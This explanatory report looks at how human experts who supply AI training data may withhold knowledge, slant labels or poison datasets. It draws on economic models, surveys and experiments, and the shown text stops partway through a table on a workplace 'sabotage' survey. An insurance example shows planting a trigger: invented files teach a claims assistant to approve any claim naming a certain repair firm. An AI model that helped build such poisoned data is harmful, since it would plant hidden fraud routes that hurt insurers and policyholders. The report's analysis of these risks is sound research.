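# How human experts can withhold, distort or poison the data that trains AI systems

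## How human expertise becomes training data

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants, first learns from an enormous amount of text that people published for other reasons. This stage, called pretraining, gives it broad knowledge and the ability to write fluently. Developers then add data from people who know a particular job, such as reviewing contracts or settling customer complaints, to make the model good at that job. This data includes worked examples, corrections, rankings of better and worse answers, and sometimes recordings of the work itself. Here, "contributor" means anyone who creates, labels, ranks or selects data that an AI system learns from.

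Developers receive only what a contributor typed, clicked or did on screen. Data from someone who withheld their best knowledge, slanted an answer for their own benefit or tried to damage the system may look like any other data. How much harm this does, and whether anyone can trace it later, depends a good deal on how the contributor's judgment gets into the model.

### Who contributes, and how far developers depend on them

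For years the typical contributor to training data was a paid annotator who drew boxes around motorcycles in street photographs or marked comments as abusive. According to *Discipline and Label* (2024), a critical history of that work, annotators commonly live in low-income countries, often earn poverty wages, and do piecework on web platforms that offer few permanent jobs.

Expert data work has grown quickly since. Firms such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, which bianet's *Humans in the machine* calls digital talent brokers, sign up lawyers, bankers, programmers and journalists to write difficult prompts, judge a model's reasoning and grade its answers. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida who appears in El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*, logs in to Mercor after her day job. Her team of 40 writes requests for a model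 to do social-work tasks on invented case files, for instance a developmental history of a pupil who needs an individual education plan. A second team reviews the model's answers and a third adds information. She estimates that the project involves hundreds of people, perhaps more.

That division of labour seems to be common. A former content marketer called Katya (a pseudonym) describes a similar project in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). Several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, composed the ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Nobody told Katya whose model she was training, and managers spoke only of "the client".

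Employees also contribute, sometimes just by doing their normal work. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) cites a programme at Meta that records employees' screens and keystrokes to train agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Other organisations want their staff's methods written down as "agent skills", which are packages of instructions, examples and scripts that an AI system uses for similar work. Volunteers contribute by writing reference articles, answering questions on forums or publishing open-source code, mostly for human readers.

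The leading developers' own documents show that they still use paid experts in 2026, but give little idea of how much they rely on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 states that the company engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), written for EU regulators, lists several other sources: private datasets from third parties, chats that users allow the company to use, its own employees' use of internal models, crawled reference sites and open-source software, and synthetic data, which other AI models generate. It gives no separate figure for data made by paid experts. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside assessment, criticizes the summary for describing the data only at a high level. OpenAI was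 no more specific about GPT-5, its flagship model of 2025. The passage reproduced in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* mentions information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate", but gives no further detail.

Judging by Mercor's finances, demand for expert data is large and growing. Weinberg and Hornstein's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports from financial documents that Mercor took in $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% of it, roughly $560 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Mercor names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts the contractors' share of gross revenue at 60–70%, which works out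 at a little over $2 million a day. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reports that by August Mercor was claiming to pay 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Either contractor pay rose very steeply during the year or the two figures count different things.

Synthetic data has not ended this demand, plausibly because some professional work can't be checked automatically. A computer can check software by running it, so a model can learn programming by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies have paid professionals to write criteria that can serve as a substitute. 凤凰网 puts the total spending at billions of dollars.

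Rutgers University seems to go too far when it says, in its account of a study by Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol, that the era of web scraping and cheap, simple annotation is largely over. Wolfe and Dangol studied social-media posts by five data firms and their chief executives, along with 29 podcasts on which those executives appeared in the second half of 2025. These sources are good evidence of how sellers of expert data see the market, but Anthropic, a buyer, still crawls the web and uses crowd workers.

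### From one correction to a trained model

Ekelhart and colleagues define expertise capture as a process in which a worker contributes judgment, the contribution persists in a form that an AI system can use, and the organisation still controls the result after the worker has stopped taking part. Their running example is a support worker who corrects an AI assistant. They built the example from published techniques and did not observe it in a company, but each step is ordinary engineering.

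Suppose a customer cannot pay a bill, and an AI assistant drafts an unsuitable reply. A worker replaces it with one that grants an approved hardship exception. The system logs the draft, the new reply and who made the change. At this point, the worker has more freedom to decide what gets recorded than anyone will have later. She can correct the reply without giving her reason, so that the log contains the exception but no rule for when to grant it. She can also leave the draft unchanged and give the customer the better answer by phone, so that the log never contains it.

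A quality team then goes through the log and turns good corrections into approved examples. Software converts each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores it in an index where the assistant can find it when a similar complaint comes in. At this stage the model isn't trained on the example but reads it along with the customer's message. Ekelhart and colleagues call everything that reaches a model in this way the context layer, and its contents usually remain separate, readable items. Reviewers also contribute by choosing which corrections to approve. For example, a reviewer who rejects every generous exception can change what the system picks up.

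The same correction can then be used for training in several forms. If someone marks the draft "unsuitable", that mark is a label, a category or score that a person attaches to an item. The worker's reply is a demonstration, a worked example of the task that a model learns to imitate. The draft and the reply together form a preference comparison, a judgment of which of two outputs is better. In the support example, the worker's edit implies that the reply is better. When a developer buys comparisons, a contractor chooses the better output and can choose the wrong one.

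Developers often use a large set of comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score, *r*. In the usual form, the probability that a contributor prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen, while an answer that leads by two points has a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the contributors' choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that score well. Through the reward model, the contributors' choices affect even the assistant's answers to questions that none of them saw.

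Fine-tuning, the step that changes the assistant itself, trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. This alters the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. In the support worker's case, the developer keeps the original weights fixed and trains an adapter, a small extra set of weights, which it later builds into a successor assistant. From this step on, interference requires access to the training data or the training system. Few support workers have that access, but an engineer who chooses what goes into the dataset still does.

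The worker's connection to her correction weakens at each stage. The log stores her name with her words, and anyone with access can find the entry or delete it. Embeddings and summaries begin to mix her judgment with client details and other people's work. Once training has absorbed the correction into the model's weights (the framework's "parameter layer"), they contain no separate entry to find. Records may show that she contributed to the dataset, but her effect on the model's behaviour is difficult to estimate and harder to remove. The company can delete a whole adapter but not her share of it. A successor model may have the skill without containing any of the original material. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that ordinary data rules fit this sequence badly, since a company may delete its logs after ninety days and still run a model that it tuned on them in week two.

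*Expertise capture* is mainly concerned with the worker, who loses access to the record of her own judgment when she leaves, while the company keeps using it. Losing track of who supplied what also hurts the company. If she had supplied something false, it would have been easiest to catch before the tuning run, while the entry was still linked to her name. The paper proposes recording, as each step happens, who supplied an item, for what purpose, and which later datasets and models it went into. According to the paper, current platforms have only parts of such a system.

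The transfer of real skill from human experts to AI systems is better established than the details of the framework. Ekelhart and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of more than 5,000 support workers who received an AI assistant trained on the conversations of successful coworkers. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained the most.

### Withholding, distortion and poisoning

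Suppose an insurer wants an AI assistant to sort property claims into "pay", "investigate" and "deny". It asks an experienced claims examiner to label several hundred old files and write a guide to the warning signs of fraud. Her labels and guide could be flawed, or never delivered, in quite different ways.

| Behaviour | What defines it | What the examiner does |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding, or evasion | The contributor leaves out knowledge that she has and that the task calls for | She labels every file correctly, but her guide omits the sign she trusts most: repair invoices whose numbers run on from one claimant to the next |
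| Distortion | The contributor gives answers that differ from her real judgment, to steer the result or protect an interest | She marks simple water-damage claims "investigate", though she would pay them at once, so that the assistant keeps sending work to her department |
| Poisoning | The contributor supplies data made to damage a model or to plant a behaviour in it | She adds invented files in which every claim that names a certain repair firm carries the label "pay", so that the firm's name will later get false claims through |
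| Honest error | The contribution is wrong or incomplete, without intent | She misreads a flood exclusion and marks a dozen excluded claims "pay" |
| Open refusal | The contributor declines, and the organisation knows it | She labels the files but tells her manager that she will not write the guide |

The repair firm's name is what researchers call a trigger, an input pattern that sets off a planted behaviour. Poisoning does not require a trigger. If the examiner scrambled her labels at random to make the assistant useless, that would also be poisoning, though a much cruder form.

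Distortion, poisoning and honest error differ in intent, which a dataset does not record. A wrong "pay" label on a flood claim could come from an examiner who is tired, one who thinks the exclusion is unfair and wants the assistant to be lenient, or one who is preparing a fraud. A reviewer can establish that the label is wrong by checking the file against the policy, but needs a pattern across many files, or evidence from outside the data, to establish why.

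Another problem with withholding is that every label and every sentence in the guide the examiner handed over may be correct. The guide leaves out the invoice numbers, and only someone who already knows about them would notice the omission.

Withholding is also hard to distinguish from honest incompleteness, because much of an expert's skill is tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, explain this using the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. An examiner who senses that a claim is off but honestly cannot say why is withholding nothing, yet she leaves the same gap in the written record as a colleague who could explain and prefers not to.

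Open refusal is easier to study, and Song and colleagues have measured it. They had 61 full-time professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management work through a simulated task from their own field, explain their reasoning and discuss the case with simulated colleagues. A language model extracted a reusable skill from all this. Each participant then decided whether an organisation could keep the material for reuse. One randomly chosen group was asked about reuse by AI systems, and the other about reuse by human professionals. In the AI group, 23 of 30 people agreed (76.7%), compared with 30 of 31 (96.8%) in the other group.

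The gap is statistically significant, but the groups are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI group runs from 59% to 88%. Results were broadly the same for a second decision, about a real repository. Participants could also release some kinds of material and withhold others, for instance by sharing their finished work but not their written reasoning. They would still be refusing openly, because whoever runs the repository can see which kinds are missing. However, the participants had no employer waiting for their answer. An examiner told to write the guide may have no way to refuse openly, and could instead leave out the invoice numbers.

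## Why a contributor may hold back

The claims examiner has a reason to leave the invoice numbers out of her guide. The insurer needs her partly because she can spot that kind of fraud. Once the guide explains what to look for in the invoice numbers, an AI assistant can check for it whether or not she still works there, and she has less bargaining power when she next asks for a raise.

Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, turned this worry into an economic model and ran a survey experiment to see how workers react to it. They use the term "knowledge supply" for the recorded part of a person's work, which a firm could use to train an AI system. This includes the examiner's guide, her emails, her phone calls and any recordings of her screen.

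### A model with two periods

The model has one firm, several workers and two periods, the present and the future. In each period, the firm and the workers agree on wages, and then each worker decides how much of her knowledge to use on the job. The more she uses, the more she produces. Between the periods, the firm trains an AI on records of the first period's work. In the second period, the firm can leave a job unfilled and still get whatever the AI produces in that job.

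The firm can't write a contract that ties a worker's first-period wage to the knowledge she reveals, because it doesn't know what she knows until she has shown it. It also can't make a binding promise about her second-period pay, and she can't bind herself to stay. Revealing more therefore earns her nothing extra now and leaves her worse off in the next round of bargaining, when the firm has an AI to fall back on.

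Her second-period wage is

w₂ = γ × (θ − α(k₁)),

or zero if the AI produces more than she does. Here θ is what she produces when she uses all her knowledge, k₁ is the knowledge that workers revealed in period one, and α(k₁) is what the AI can produce after learning from it. The share γ is the worker's part of whatever the two sides gain by reaching an agreement. As α rises, her wage falls.

Suppose a single worker's full knowledge yields 10 a period, and she and the firm split the gains equally (γ = 0.5). The AI can replace 60% of whatever she has revealed. In period one, she can hide up to 4 of the 10 at no cost. To simplify the paper's model, suppose also that she and the firm bargain over each period's output separately.

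Without AI, the worker and the firm get 5 each in both periods. If there is an AI but the worker doesn't know about it, they still get 5 each in the first period. In the second, the firm could get 6 without her, so hiring her adds only 4. She gets 2 of that, and the firm ends up with 8. If she knows about the AI and hides 4, first-period output falls from 10 to 6 and each side gets 3. The AI can then produce only 3.6, so hiring her in the second period adds 6.4, of which she gets 3.2.

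| | Worker, period 1 | Worker, period 2 | Worker, total | Firm, total | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| AI, worker unaware | 5 | 2 | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| AI, worker hides 4 | 3 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 16 |

The worker hides 4 because she decides what to reveal after she and the firm have fixed the first-period wage. At that point, hiding 4 raises her future pay by 1.2 and costs her nothing. The firm expects this and agrees to a wage of only 3, so she ends up with 6.2 instead of the 7 that an unaware worker gets. She would do better if she could promise to reveal everything, but the firm can't check such a promise, so it won't pay for it.

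The firm also loses a little, getting 9.8 instead of 10. It would be better off without the AI if it could convince the worker that it would never build one. Cullen and colleagues prove a more extreme result. If workers can hide everything at no cost, and the AI could never outperform them, they reveal nothing in period one, so the AI is worthless and everyone is strictly worse off than if the technology didn't exist. With the numbers above, each side would get 5 over the two periods.

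In the paper itself, the parties look ahead when they bargain in period one. A sole expert who sees the AI coming can get a higher starting wage by threatening to refuse the job, which would leave the firm with nothing to train on. Under those rules, the worker in the example would get 4.8 in period one instead of 3, and both sides would finish with 8. Hiding still reduces output by 4, but the worker and the firm share the loss equally.

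The simpler numbers fit a group of interchangeable workers better. If two or more people know exactly the same things, and the AI copies whoever reveals the most, one person's refusal to take the job makes no difference to the AI, so she can't charge extra in advance. Even the paper's fuller bargaining model then gives 6.2 and 9.8 per worker, as long as all of them hide knowledge.

If her colleagues have already shown the AI everything, she can't protect her wage by hiding the same knowledge, and if hiding takes any effort, she may as well stop. So the group could settle into everyone hiding, or into everyone revealing and getting 7 even though they all know what the firm is doing. Cullen and colleagues show more generally that each worker's best contribution never falls, and may rise, as the others contribute more.

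### The same habit on the factory floor

Industrial workers also held back a century ago. Stanley Mathewson's *Restriction of Output Among Unorganized Workers* (1931) described non-union workers who deliberately produced less than they could, often because they expected management to cut their pay per piece or lay some of them off if they worked faster. The sociologist Donald Roy observed the same practice after taking a job in a machine shop in the 1940s. His *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952) reported that operators on well-paid jobs stopped at a customary level of earnings because they believed that earning more would lead to a lower piece rate.

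Economists call this the ratchet effect. People hide how well they can perform because good performance now leads to worse terms later. The same mechanism operates in the AI model, with the AI in place of the new piece rate. The threat to the operators was milder in one respect, because the shop still needed them after a rate cut, while a firm may have less need for people to do a job once an AI has learned it.

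Piece-rate workers also earned less on any day they held back. In the AI model, a worker's current wage doesn't depend on what she reveals, so she has even less reason to share what she knows.

The factory cases also suggest how a group might stay in the "everyone hides" state. Workers on a shop floor could see each other's output and pressure anyone who worked too fast. But contractors who write training data from home often don't know their colleagues, or even the client. If a lawyer leaves out her best test for a dangerous contract clause, someone else on the project may well supply it. People with rare knowledge, or small teams whose members trust each other, should therefore gain the most from hiding what they know.

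Roy found a second kind of restriction, which he called goldbricking. On badly paid jobs, the operators slowed down because they thought the extra money wasn't worth the effort. This had nothing to do with future bargaining. A doctor who gets a flat fee for each answer written as training data might similarly leave out a rare exception because explaining it would take another twenty minutes.

### What workers say, and what they do when money is involved

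For their 2025 draft, Cullen and colleagues recruited 1,039 full-time employees in the US through Prolific, a paid-survey website. Their answers suggest they had plenty they could withhold. In areas such as dealing with clients and managing projects, more than 80% said they had knowledge that their employer's documents and training materials don't contain. Roughly six in ten said their private messages or personal AI accounts held information relevant to their work. However, 72% of the participants managed someone, so they weren't a typical group of workers.

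They also knew little about where AI skills come from. Three questions tested whether they understood the importance of data from people, and only about 9% got all three right. So in early 2025, most of them were closer to the unaware worker in the model than to the one who hides.

Each participant watched one of two videos, chosen at random, that lasted about two minutes. Both described what AI can do in an office, such as handling customer calls and filing expense reports. The treatment video added that AI systems can learn these tasks from recordings of people at work. This raised awareness, with the treatment group answering an average of 1.5 out of three new questions correctly, compared with 1.0 in the control group.

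However, the treatment video also told viewers that an AI could keep using their expertise after they left the job, and that the AI's owner could share their skills with anyone. The difference between the groups therefore measures a reaction to a fairly pointed warning, and a dry notice in a staff handbook might have less effect.

The main result concerns intentions. Participants said how willing they would be to share their skills with their employer by recording a demonstration, documenting their work, accepting more monitoring, or handing over private messages and AI prompts. The researchers averaged the refusals into a "withholding index", which rose by 35% in the treatment group. The absolute change is small, from about 13% of requests to about 17%, and most people said they would still share. Of the individual measures, only unwillingness to write documentation showed a statistically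 significant difference at the usual 5% threshold. It was 9.7% in the control group and 4.3 percentage points higher in the treatment group.

Participants also said how they would change their work if their employer monitored it. The draft calls deliberate underperformance "sandbagging" and measures it by slower work, lower quality and less use of official systems. With the warning, the combined index rose by 19%, but this wasn't statistically significant. Most of the increase came from people who said they would avoid official channels, which would keep their work out of the record. The share who said they would do worse work barely moved, from 7.5% to 7.7%, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries about bad data.

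These are all answers to hypothetical questions. To get closer to real behaviour, Cullen and colleagues told participants, all of whom earned money from surveys, about a venture to build AI models that answer surveys the way people would. They then asked each participant for permission to use that day's responses to develop such models. About 95% of the control group and about 92% of the treatment group agreed, a difference that was only marginally significant.

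The researchers then asked what payment people would want for a 100-minute follow-up survey to train such a model. The control group asked for $49 on average and the treatment group for about $13 more. When the question included a reminder that the researchers might use someone else's data if the price was too high, the control group asked for $37 and the treatment group for about $4 more. Neither gap was significant, but the pattern fits the theory that people who know what their data is for may want more money, and that competition limits how much they dare to ask for.

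The March 2026 version has a better test, because people who refused gave up money. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, 971 people from Prolific took part. Half watched a video explaining that AI could learn from records of people's behaviour, including their own survey responses. When the researchers offered participants a $10 bonus for their past survey data, 41% of those who had watched the video refused, compared with 25% of the control group. Those who had watched it were also less willing to take future surveys at their existing pay. Given the group sizes, the 16-point gap has a margin of error of roughly six points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

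Each experiment shows only the difference between its own groups, so comparing this result with the 2025 figures can't establish that workers became more suspicious within a year. In the draft, about 5% of the control group refused to share data for free, while in the later version 25% refused to share it for $10. The two requests must have struck people quite differently.

The paid choice also measures open refusal, while the model is about workers who hide what they know. The evidence that the warning makes hiding more likely still consists of stated intentions. (Survey studies of knowledge hiding ask how often people conceal things from colleagues, which is a separate question.)

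Treating the 41% as confirmation of the model has a further problem. One person's survey answers would hardly improve an AI trained on hundreds of people. A participant who cared only about future earnings, and who expected others to sell, should therefore have taken the $10, since the AI would be built anyway. The theory predicts this choice for interchangeable workers. Those who refused may have overestimated how much their own data mattered, or had other reasons, such as privacy, loyalty to other survey-takers or dislike of the idea.

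Song and colleagues found a similar mixture when they asked their 61 professionals about their motives. People in the AI group expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them than people in the human group did, and they mentioned replacement more often. But the most common worry in both groups was that someone would take their knowledge out of context and misapply it. Those who agreed to share also released their conversations with coworkers less often than their finished work or written reasoning, partly, they said, because the conversations contained sensitive details. One task concerned an employee who had complained about a manager in confidence. A human resources officer who keeps that conversation out of a training set withholds knowledge mainly to protect someone else.

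Some contributors seem to hold back because they fear weakening their bargaining position, but this is probably only one of several motives. Job guarantees would not address the concerns of people who are protecting a client or who think the AI would misuse what they say.

### Who has a claim to the expertise

The employer can claim the data partly because it paid for the work. Under the US doctrine of "work for hire", what employees produce as part of their job belongs to the firm, and Cullen and colleagues note that US law generally gives workers no explicit rights over the data their work generates. The employer also supplies much of what is in the record. A log of how the examiner handled an insurance claim contains the policyholder's details and the insurer's rules, along with her judgment. Ekelhart and colleagues therefore describe the resulting resource as jointly produced.

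Half the workers in the 2025 control group agreed that an employer who pays for work should have the right to what employees create, including recordings of how they work. Only 14% disagreed.

The worker can reply that her wage covered the use of her skill but not a permanent copy of it. She may have spent twenty years acquiring that skill, much of that time with other employers. Ajunwa argues in *AI and Captured Capital* that firms take something of value when they collect worker data to build algorithms that may replace the same workers. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, she wants the law to treat this data as capital and give it to the workers. Cullen and colleagues add that legislators designed the work-for-hire doctrine for products such as reports, when a complete record of someone's mouse clicks was neither valuable nor practical to collect. After the treatment video,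 the share of participants who strongly disagreed with the employer's claim rose from about 6% to 11%.

The insurer seems to have a strong claim to the file itself, but a much weaker one to the examiner's way of reading it. But a recording contains both the file and the reading, and a model learns from them together. Cullen and colleagues concede that the legal basis for worker ownership may be hard to define, because workers typically create the data with the firm's equipment and intellectual property.

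### How ownership changes the incentive to share

Who owns the data affects how much of it workers will provide. Suppose each worker could decide whether her employer may train an AI on her data, and at what price. In the model, if she and the firm fail to agree in period two, the firm loses her labour and has to remove her data from the AI. She then has no reason to hide data, since better data can only strengthen her position. This fully solves the problem for the sole expert in the earlier example. Without her, the firm would have neither a worker nor an AI, so she gets 5 in each period, and she and the firm each get 10 in total again.

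Now suppose three workers have identical knowledge and the AI copies the best of them. If one refuses to sell, the firm trains on the other two and gets the same AI, which still produces 6. Hiring her adds 4, so she gets 2. The same is true of each worker, so all three share everything and end up with 7 each over the two periods, no better off than the worker who never knew about the AI. The firm gets 13 per worker.

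Each sale weakens the position of the other workers, and the seller doesn't bear that loss. Economists call this an externality. Cullen and colleagues prove that when at least three workers have identical and fully interchangeable knowledge, individual ownership leaves all of them worse off than they would be without AI, even if they have all the bargaining power. In the example, they would then get 4 each in the second period, compared with 10 without AI.

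Real colleagues know different things, so the damage would usually be smaller. But when their knowledge overlaps, each person's data adds less to the AI than it would alone, so payments based on what each person adds may total much less than the AI is worth.

Collective ownership closes this gap by changing what happens when talks fail. The workers bargain as one union, and without an agreement the firm can use nobody's data, so it can no longer use one worker's data to weaken another's bargaining position. The three workers get 5 each in period two, which brings them back to 10 in total. They also have no reason to hide anything as long as the union doesn't pay a person less for revealing more, and an equal split would meet that condition.

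If the AI makes someone more productive, the workers share in the gain. If one of the three is replaced by a novice who produces only 4 on his own, the AI's help raises his output to 6 and total output from 24 to 26, and the union gets half of the increase. A ban on workplace surveillance would also remove the motive to hide, but it would prevent that extra output.

The workers in the experiment preferred individual ownership, the arrangement that the model warns about. Only the treatment group answered these questions. The draft reports support for individual ownership as about 70% in its text but 64% in its chart. Collective ownership had 46% support, about the same as a ban on using work data for AI, and the most opposition, at 17%. The workers may not have thought about how they would be affected if their colleagues sold their own data. They might also doubt that a union would represent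 them well, whereas the model assumes that it would.

The model treats the union as wanting the highest total income for its members. In practice, an examiner with twenty years' experience may not want to split the proceeds equally with someone hired last month, and if she thinks the split is unfair, she has a reason to hold back again. The model also has only one firm, and its workers have nowhere else to go. A union at one insurer could withdraw all its members' data, but the insurer might then buy an AI from a company that had paid examiners elsewhere to train it. The market for expert data makes this a realistic option.

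The model is also limited in how it treats dishonest data. Cullen and colleagues list contaminating data as one form of withholding, but their model represents it only as a smaller contribution, so nothing a worker supplies can make the AI worse than if she had supplied nothing. The model can explain why the examiner omits the invoice numbers, but it explains little about why she might plant false claims or how much harm they would do.

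Legal scholars have reached a similar conclusion about individual rights. In *Data Rights for Workers*, Kim and Leavitt point out that nearly all recent data protection laws and proposals exclude workers. They argue that extending these laws to workers would do little good, since the laws assume an individual consumer and ignore the particular ways firms' data practices can harm workers. The same concern applies to intellectual property protection for worker expertise, one of the nine policy directions that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) consider in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*. If every worker held such a right separately, colleagues with similar skills could still undercut each other.

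Actors already have an arrangement that combines a collective rule with individual consent. In 2023, as Cullen and colleagues recount, the Screen Actors Guild won contract terms that stop studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent. Because the actors won the rule together, a studio at least cannot make waiving it a standard condition of every job.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) suggests bargaining on a larger scale. Trusted intermediaries would represent large groups of information producers, such as researchers and journalists, and negotiate with AI companies over payment, reporting and how the companies may use the data. This would work better against the insurer that buys elsewhere, but the intermediary would need to represent a large share of the people with the relevant knowledge.

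Firms could also try to change the incentive without giving up ownership, for example through payment rules that reward truthful answers or through public credit. In the study by Song and colleagues, credit and continued control over the material were expected to raise willingness to share by more in the AI group than in the human group, though some participants preferred to stay anonymous.

Cullen's *Creating AI Coworkers* describes a field experiment that should show whether credit encourages employees to share their knowledge in a real company. It began in July 2026 and is due to run until July 2027 at a large consulting firm, whose employees can train AI agents on their own knowledge. Half of them, chosen at random, receive recognition, visibility and promotion opportunities for the agents they create. The experiment also varies whether the firm combines similar agents, which would make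 it harder for a consultant to remain the only source of what she knows.

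## How often contributors withhold or falsify

Organisational researchers were measuring how often people withhold knowledge well before AI developers began paying lawyers and doctors for their expertise. Nearly all of this research is about what employees hide from their colleagues, so it gives only a rough idea of what contributors might hide from an AI system. There is much less evidence on training data itself, and it is more recent.

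### Hiding knowledge from colleagues

In *Knowledge Hiding in Organizations*, Connelly, Zweig and colleagues (2012) gave what is now the standard definition of knowledge hiding, which is deliberately withholding or concealing knowledge that someone else has requested. They identified three forms of hiding across three studies that used different methods, and distrust predicted all three forms.

Suppose a new colleague asks the claims examiner how she spots a fake repair bill. If she gives him a wrong answer, or promises to explain later but doesn't intend to, that is evasive hiding. If she pretends not to know what he is talking about, she is playing dumb. If she tells him that the fraud unit doesn't allow her to discuss its methods, that is rationalised hiding, which doesn't have to involve deception, according to *A Bibliometric Analysis of Knowledge-Hiding Research*.

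The definition requires a request and a decision not to meet it. *A German translation and adaptation of the knowledge hiding scale* (2026) therefore separates hiding from hoarding, in which people keep knowledge to themselves but share it if asked. An examiner who never thought to mention the invoice numbers isn't hiding them either. The Queen's School of Business *Research Brief* on the 2012 paper adds that people who don't share knowledge usually don't have it.

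All this makes it hard to apply the figures to training data. A high score for knowledge hiding can come from wrong answers, which would count as distortion if they went into a dataset, or from honest refusals. The definition also excludes some behaviour that matters for AI. A support worker who gives a customer the better answer by phone, so it never reaches the log, isn't hiding knowledge in this sense, because she didn't withhold it from anyone who asked for it.

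People may also report their own knowledge hiding inaccurately. In *Understanding counterproductive knowledge behavior* (2016), 691 employees of North American credit unions tended to believe that they hid less than their co-workers did. That can't be true of everyone, so either they understated their own hiding or they overestimated their colleagues'. A survey that asks people only about themselves can't show which.

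### Do worries about AI go with more hiding?

Three recent surveys in China studied withholding by employees. *When robot knocks, knowledge locks* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) asked 311 employees whether AI could replace them at work, and two weeks later asked how much they hid from colleagues. *From Synergy to Strain* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025) asked 348 employees of firms that use AI about job insecurity in general. *The effects of generative AI usage on employee knowledge behavior* (Liu, Gao and Yu, 2026) asked 428 workers in Shanghai about job insecurity and how much they used generative AI.

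The last column of the table uses each correlation to estimate what percentage of the employees in the upper half for the worry (or for AI use) were also in the upper half for hiding. The estimate assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. With no relationship, it would be 50%.

| Survey | Employees | Measure compared with hiding | Correlation | Also in upper half for hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
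| Liu and colleagues (2025) | 311 | Belief that AI could replace them | 0.40 | 63% |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | 348 | Job insecurity | 0.30 | 60% |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | 428 | Job insecurity | 0.22 | 57% |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | 428 | Use of generative AI | 0.10 | 53% |

People who worry about their jobs report more hiding on average, but there are many exceptions in both directions. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 16% of the variation in hiding. None of the surveys can show that the worry caused the hiding. Distrust of managers, for example, might lead an employee both to fear for her job and to keep things from her colleagues.

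The details give further reason for caution. The 2025 survey of 311 employees gives different figures for some statistics in its text and its tables. Li and colleagues found participants through professional contacts and distributed the questionnaires with the help of HR departments, which is a poor way to get people to admit to hiding things at work. They estimate that a one-point increase in working with AI, on a five-point scale, is associated with only 0.06 points more hiding through job insecurity. Their separate estimates for employees with low and high trust in AI are 0.28 and 0.13, but one would expect the overall figure to lie between them.

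In the Shanghai survey, use of generative AI was more strongly associated with sharing knowledge (0.34) than with hiding it (0.10). This is encouraging, but a sample question on sharing is about whether colleagues in the respondent's team share their expertise, while one on hiding is about the respondent's own reluctance. People may judge their team and themselves by different standards.

That question about hiding is also the closest of any in the three surveys to AI training. It covers people's reluctance to turn their personal knowledge and experience into organisational knowledge, which is roughly what the insurer wants from the examiner's guide. The average hiding score was 2.7 out of 5 in Shanghai and 3.6 in the survey of 311 employees, which used different questions. Neither average measures how many people hid something in a given month.

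### When the recipient is an AI system

Song and colleagues asked a more relevant question, since their participants decided whether an AI system could reuse their own material. The AI group agreed less often, but this difference depends on very few people. Seven people refused in the AI group and one in the human group. If one of the seven had agreed, the difference would not have been significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.053 instead of 0.026).

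Before deciding whether to share, participants in the experiment could also withhold information quietly by editing or deleting any point that the language model had extracted from their work. They generally changed little. This is only weak evidence of openness, because they didn't yet know that anyone would ask to keep the material, and they could still refuse when someone did.

Written reasoning showed the largest gap of any single kind of material, with 20 of 30 people releasing it to AI and 27 of 31 releasing it to humans. A developer would probably want this material most, since it explains why an expert made a decision. The gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.073), but with groups this small the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

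*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a university team that was building a chatbot to advise instructors on their teaching. One of the researchers worked alongside the team for 12 weeks in 2025. The team paid 18 experts by the hour to answer questions from a simulated instructor, and collected more than 130 dialogues.

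One of the experts remarked that the simulator was trying to take their job while they were "giving it all my tips and tricks". This person was apparently uneasy but shared anyway. Trust may have helped, because the experts said they would have been less comfortable contributing to a commercial product.

The same expert could get through only two or three dialogues at a time because the questions kept repeating, and looked for the more interesting ones. If others did the same, a model trained on these dialogues would get too few examples of the dull questions that instructors ask all the time, even if nobody meant to hide anything. The researchers didn't compare what the experts wrote with what they knew, so the study can't show whether anyone also withheld anything on purpose.

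### The 29% who admit to "sabotage"

In April 2026, Angelo (2026) reported in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* that 29% of employees surveyed, and 44% of the Gen Z workers among them, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. The survey covered 2,400 knowledge workers in the US, the UK and Europe, half of them senior executives.

"Sabotage" turns out to include many things that have little to do with training data:

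| What counted as sabotage | Possible effect on training data |
|---|---|
| Entering confidential company information into public AI tools | May give an outside developer more expertise to learn from |
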